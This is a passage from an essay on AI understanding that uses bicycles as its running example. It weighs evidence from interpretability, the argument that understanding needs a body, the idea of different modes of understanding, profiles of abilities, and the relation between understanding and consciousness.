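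This goes beyond the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, which also responded to real spiders and to other characters. The intervention shows that the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the feature was set to ten times its maximum, a level that never occurs in normal use. The method for finding features is also disputed, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that it can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts.

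Their account explains how a model can combine good answers with strange mistakes. The same model may use a general mechanism for one question and a crude shortcut for the next, so researchers have to ask which one produced a particular answer. CLIP, for example, has partly separate machinery for doodles, which suggests that its concept of a bicycle is shared across some styles of picture but not others. The account assumes that grasping connections is what matters for understanding, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that understanding requires a body or experience.

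Similarity to human concepts is another kind of internal evidence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on text and images came to represent objects much as people do, without being trained to do so. This suggests that the models grasp how concepts relate to one another, but a model could group bicycles with scooters, as people do, without representing what a bicycle's chain is for.

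### Knowledge that comes from having a body

Browning and LeCun argue in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that no amount of training on language alone will make a system understand the world as people do. They attribute this to language itself, which captures only a small part of what people know. In their view, practical know-how is older and more basic than anything people put into sentences, and people understand sentences because they already have this know-how.

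Riding a bicycle illustrates this argument. To turn right, a rider first steers slightly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean to the right. Most riders do this without knowing it, so they couldn't write it down for a model to read. Engineers have described the effect, but reading their description doesn't teach anyone to ride.

Taken literally, the essay's thesis doesn't cover models that train on images, but its reasoning partly applies to them. A photograph of a cyclist doesn't record the forces on the handlebars, and a model trained only on pictures can't learn from the results of its own steering. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has kept to the general position. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he maintained in an April 2026 lecture that human-like intelligence needs a different approach from large language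 models.

The embodied view is much more persuasive about know-how than about other kinds of understanding. An engineer who has never been able to ride a bicycle can still understand why it stays upright. A defender of the view could reply that the engineer has pushed and balanced other things, whereas a model has never acted on anything. Researchers could test this by training one model on videos of bicycles and another on the same videos plus a robot's attempts to ride, then asking both about unfamiliar changes to a bicycle. If the second model did no better, the body would matter less for causal understanding than Browning and LeCun suppose.

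### Several modes or a profile of abilities

Mitchell and Krakauer propose that models may have a different mode of understanding from people. People build compact causal models from little data, which Mitchell and Krakauer compare to the progress from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Newton's single law of gravity. Large networks instead extract enormous numbers of correlations, sometimes with better results. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures very accurately. Each mode suits different problems, and Mitchell and Krakauer expect people to keep an advantage where data are scarce and causes are clear.

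Mitchell and Krakauer made this proposal in 2022. Their claim that AI systems of the time showed only limited signs of causal and counterfactual reasoning may no longer describe current models, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a mode of understanding, because a pocket calculator is also more accurate than people at arithmetic, and nobody credits it with a new kind of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer call for methods that reveal the mechanisms behind each mode, and Beckmann and Queloz's levels are one attempt to say which mechanisms should count.

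A more radical option is to drop the word "understanding" and report a profile of abilities. A hypothetical model might name 99% of bicycles in photographs and 85% in drawings, but notice a missing chain only 40% of the time. A repair shop would learn more from those figures than from a verdict on whether the model "understands bicycles". A profile also avoids a verdict that depends on the choice of theory. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may lack understanding on accounts that require an adequate internal model of the world, whatever it achieves by other standards. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) keeps the word but takes a step towards such a profile, with a framework that people can adapt by choosing which questions, answers and explanations matter.

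Profiles leave out aboutness and experience, which aren't abilities. They also lose the main benefit of the word "understanding", letting people predict one ability from another. A customer who hears a mechanic explain gears assumes that the mechanic can also adjust them. Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions are less reliable for models, at least for those they tested. This is a good practical reason to prefer profiles for models, even for someone who thinks that models understand a great deal. If the abilities are as closely linked in later models as they are in people, the word will become useful for models too.

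### Understanding and consciousness

*Functional understanding* consists of abilities and the internal states that produce them. It doesn't establish consciousness, because a complete description of how a model recognises a bicycle and predicts the effect of a broken chain can leave open whether the model experiences anything. Some philosophers deny that understanding is possible without consciousness. Searle later linked the two, and Terry Horgan argued in 2013 that thought can't really be about anything without states that have a felt character. These philosophers would have to show what experience contributes to understanding that the right functions can't. This is difficult, because a being that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would pass every test of understanding, and natural selection couldn't have favoured people over such beings. If Horgan is right, correct answers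 would no longer be enough to prove that a model understands, because they don't prove that it is conscious.

Someone could also deny the separation by holding that consciousness is just the right functional organisation. They would have to defend that theory of consciousness and then show that a particular model has that organisation, since recognising bicycles may require much less. Showing that the model has moral status would take a further argument, for instance that it can suffer or that things can go well or badly for it, because predicting what a broken chain will do to a bicycle doesn't require either.
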